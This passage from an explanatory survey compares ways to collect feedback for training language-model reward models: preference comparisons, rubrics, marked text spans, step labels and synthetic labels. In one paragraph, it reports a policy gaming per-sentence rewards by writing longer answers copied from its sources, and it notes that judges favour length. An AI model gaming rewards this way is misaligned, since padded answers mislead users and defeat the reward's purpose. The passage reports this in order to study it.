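*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) then collected 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many. Over 6,400 people took part, including software engineers for code and fluent speakers for 13 languages. The best reward models, each trained on only part of the data, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about ten points above the best earlier results. A model trained on all the data scored 78.5% and 68.9%, barely more than the 77.3% and 68.6% from the older, smaller set of comparisons.

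Annotators' preferences can explain why adding labels helped so little. The model trained on English data was strongly affected by answer length. It picked the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was longer. For the model trained on the multilingual data, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A model trained only on the code comparisons did poorly on tests of whether code works, probably because the instructions also asked annotators to consider comments and style.

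The ranking changed again when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train policies. The English reward model did worse than the multilingual one on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 69.8 for the policy trained with the multilingual model. Some of that advantage may come from the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers.

### Rewards built from written criteria

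A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, each of which an answer either meets or fails. A judge, usually a language model, checks the criteria one by one, and their weights turn the verdicts into a reward:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

For the question about boiling water, the criteria might be that the answer says water boils sooner (weight 3), explains the lower boiling point (weight 2), and mentions that food takes longer to cook (weight 1). The reply that water takes longer to boil meets only the second criterion, so it scores 2/6, or 0.33.

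*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on individual criteria can be used to compare two answers, but can't be recovered from the comparison alone. If two answers score 0.33 and 0.83, the second is better, but a person who only says they prefer the second has not said which criteria it met.

Adding up the weights also loses information. In the example, an answer that only says water boils sooner scores 3/6, and so does one that gets this wrong but meets the other two criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a method from exam scoring. The method treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about an answer's overall quality, and gives more influence to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. Across four test sets, it scored 1.7 points higher than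 GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Rubrics have also been tested directly against overall preferences. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from written feedback that more than 7,000 people had given on 40,821 pairs of answers. A language model turned this feedback into 1.2 million yes-or-no judgements on principles such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", and strict filtering kept about 100,000 of them. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority view matched the extracted judgement in 88.9% of cases.

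Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on these judgements can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on the same prompts and answers. However, the judgements took more human effort to collect. Each piece of feedback was 50 to 250 words long, and a 150-word paragraph takes nearly four minutes to type at 40 words a minute. Picking the better answer and giving a one-sentence reason is much quicker. The extra writing makes the reward model more flexible, because users can name a principle when they use it, much as the user of a walking robot can change the target for speed.

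### Do fixed attributes miss what annotators value?

A comparison can reflect anything annotators care about, including things that a fixed list of attribute scores leaves out. When a language model classified the written reasons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views or writing style. The five attributes therefore seem to cover most of what these annotators said they cared about.

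But the annotators had just scored those attributes, and their instructions told them to rank instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity in that order, so their reasons would naturally use the same ideas. "Helpfulness" is also so broad that it covers almost any reason for liking an answer. People may not mention, or even notice, everything that sways them. An annotator impressed by a long answer may sincerely write that it was more informative.

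The feedback used in *RLBFF* was not limited to a fixed list of principles, and it yielded 1,414 different ones. The most common words in them were clarity, accuracy and relevance, so a short list would again have captured the main themes. The rest were rarer, narrower principles, such as avoiding repetition, that might matter a great deal for one prompt and not at all for another.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that one generic list of criteria applied to every prompt did worse than criteria written for each prompt, because the generic list missed specific requirements and common mistakes. Even criteria written for a prompt can be incomplete. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training and turns their differences into new criteria, which improved results by up to eight percentage points over human-written criteria alone.

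The objection therefore applies more to a fixed list of attributes than to attributes in general. Comparisons can reveal a missing criterion, which annotators or a program can then name and score separately.

### Marking the wrong passage

Wu and colleagues had workers read answers to factual questions and mark irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and information missing from the answers. Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers therefore trained separate reward models to judge phrases, sentences and the completeness of the whole answer. Missing information has no location in the answer, so the researchers trained the completeness model on comparisons they derived from the workers' labels.

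A phrase or sentence gets a reward of +1 if the reward model detects no error and −1 if it detects one. This reward is multiplied by 0.3 for relevance or 0.5 for facts. In the example about boiling water, the false claim about boiling time gets −0.5 for facts and the true claim about temperature gets +0.5. The policy can then learn which sentence to change, whereas a single score for the answer would penalize both.

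But adding up rewards for each sentence lets a model make up for an error by writing more. Correcting the false claim would gain 1.0, while adding another true, relevant sentence would gain 0.8. The relevance reward helps to limit this. When Wu and colleagues removed it, answers became about three-quarters longer, as the model copied large parts of its source material.

The baseline used human comparisons from the same workers. For each question, workers either marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers in all six pairs. Either task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so the 2,800 questions took roughly 280 hours with each method. This is one of the few tests in which both methods used equal human time.

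Training on marked errors led to fewer errors of all three kinds. This measure favours the marking method, since the reward models had learned to detect those same kinds of error. When people judged overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred the model trained on marks on 30.5% and the one trained on comparisons on 24.5%, and the rest were ties. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about three times in ten.

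CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found a larger difference in annotation time. Their annotators took 455 seconds per pair on average to read two long answers, highlight passages they liked or disliked, tick reasons and then choose the better answer, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. Highlighting and ticking reasons added only 9% because most of the effort goes into reading. White's participants compared two short robot clips in about seven seconds, so adding marks there could easily double the time.

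A language model turned the highlights into training data by rewriting each answer one disliked passage at a time. Each version formed a pair with the one before it, and the newer version counted as better. Guan and colleagues had found such pairs hard to obtain for robots, but a language model can write them.

| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 |
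| Choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Step-by-step edits | 1634 |

The 169-point gap means that step-by-step edits would beat choices about 73% of the time. The evidence is limited, though, because four people made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%.

The study also can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the rewriting. A language model asked to improve its answers without human marks might have produced useful pairs too. CH-Wang and colleagues mention model-written feedback but did not test it.

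Their annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which exact passages to highlight. Nobody had asked them to find every flaw, so a passage that one annotator left unmarked wasn't necessarily good. The step-by-step method tolerates this because it trains only on passages that someone disliked. A reward model that treats every unmarked sentence as correct, as Wu and colleagues' does, needs annotators who mark thoroughly.

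### Marking the wrong step

One wrong step in a mathematical solution can make the rest wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions, or nearly 11 labels per solution. To be accepted, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test.

Studies usually compare step labels with outcome supervision rather than with human comparisons. As *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) explains, an outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer is correct. Given the right answer, a program can check this without human work. The benefit of step labels therefore has to justify all the work of producing them. Even if step labels outperform outcome supervision, that doesn't show they would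 outperform comparisons collected in the same number of hours.

The number of step labels can also overstate how much information annotators provide. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators mark the first significant error; every step before it counts as correct, and every later step as incorrect. One mark on a ten-step solution therefore produces ten labels, but the annotator is choosing among only 11 answers (one of the ten steps or "no error"), which conveys at most 3.5 bits.

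The rule also labels a later step as wrong even if it follows sensibly from the earlier mistake. *ToolComp* (2025), a dataset of tasks in which a model uses tools such as search, avoids this by having annotators rewrite each wrong step before the model continues. Each new step then builds on correct steps, but annotators have to know how to do the task as well as recognise mistakes.

A program can often find the wrong step without a person's help. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes methods that have a model finish the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If seven of eight attempts succeed from step 3 but only one of eight from step 4, step 4 probably contains an error. The success rate is only an imperfect sign of whether a step is correct, because the model may recover from a mistake or fail after a correct step. The method also requires a known final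 answer, so it wouldn't work for essays.

Models can also label steps by reading them. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model to search for information and answer questions, and uses a language model to judge each step. In a manual check of 50 runs, 84% of the labels matched human judgments. This is encouraging, but 50 runs are too few to rule out errors that appear only in unusual cases.

### When models give the labels

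Human labels cost far more than labels from models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of a human preference label at about a dollar or more, and that of a model's label at less than a cent. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives 50 cents to a dollar for a human label and 0.1 to 1 cent for a model's label.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human-labelled and synthetic pairs at equal spending. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and that a synthetic pair, in which one model writes both answers and another chooses between them, costs one to two cents. A thousand dollars therefore buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for general helpfulness. They trained three small language models on each kind of data, and another model judged the results.

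Human data never outperformed synthetic data at the same cost. On helpfulness, synthetic data gave most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. With 13,000 dollars of human data from HelpSteer3, two of the three models overtook their best synthetic result. On summarisation, no model overtook its best synthetic result using human data. Small amounts of human data made one model worse at summarising, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. Mixing the two sources generally did no better than using the better one alone.

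However, price can't explain the summarisation result. About 5,200 synthetic pairs, which cost $100, were enough for most of the improvement, while 10,000 human pairs never matched the best result from synthetic pairs. The two kinds of data contain different answers. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers and only then learned from the comparisons, so better-written answers would improve the results regardless of who labelled them. The human summarisation data dates from 2020, when language models wrote much worse. To isolate the effect of the labels, a study would need people and models to judge the same answers.

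The model that judged the results might also favor the same things as the model that chose the synthetic preferences. Banerjee and colleagues compared the judging model's choices with those of two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. The model agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

Other tests do favour reward models that share the preferences of whoever decided the right answers. On parts of RewardBench where people had decided them, the best *HelpSteer2-Preference* reward model came within about two points of a rival whose training data seems to have included GPT-4's judgements. Where GPT-4 had decided them, the *HelpSteer2-Preference* model trailed by 11 to 19 points. The rival's larger lead there apparently came from having learned GPT-4's preferences rather than from better judgement.

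*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes synthetic preferences as having low noise but high bias. Extra labels average out noise but not bias. If a model has a slight bias toward long answers, that bias will affect its labels across all 98,000 pairs. The textbook recommends starting with model feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback later.

Cheap labels make detailed feedback more attractive. If it costs one cent to have a model check one criterion, checking ten criteria for two answers costs 20 cents, less than one human comparison. Yazdani and colleagues still count the growing number of checks as a drawback, because training may require scoring a great many answers. If a model does the scoring, people can spend their time writing the criteria and checking the model's judgments, which a project does once for many answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* found expert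 guidance crucial even when a model wrote the rubrics.
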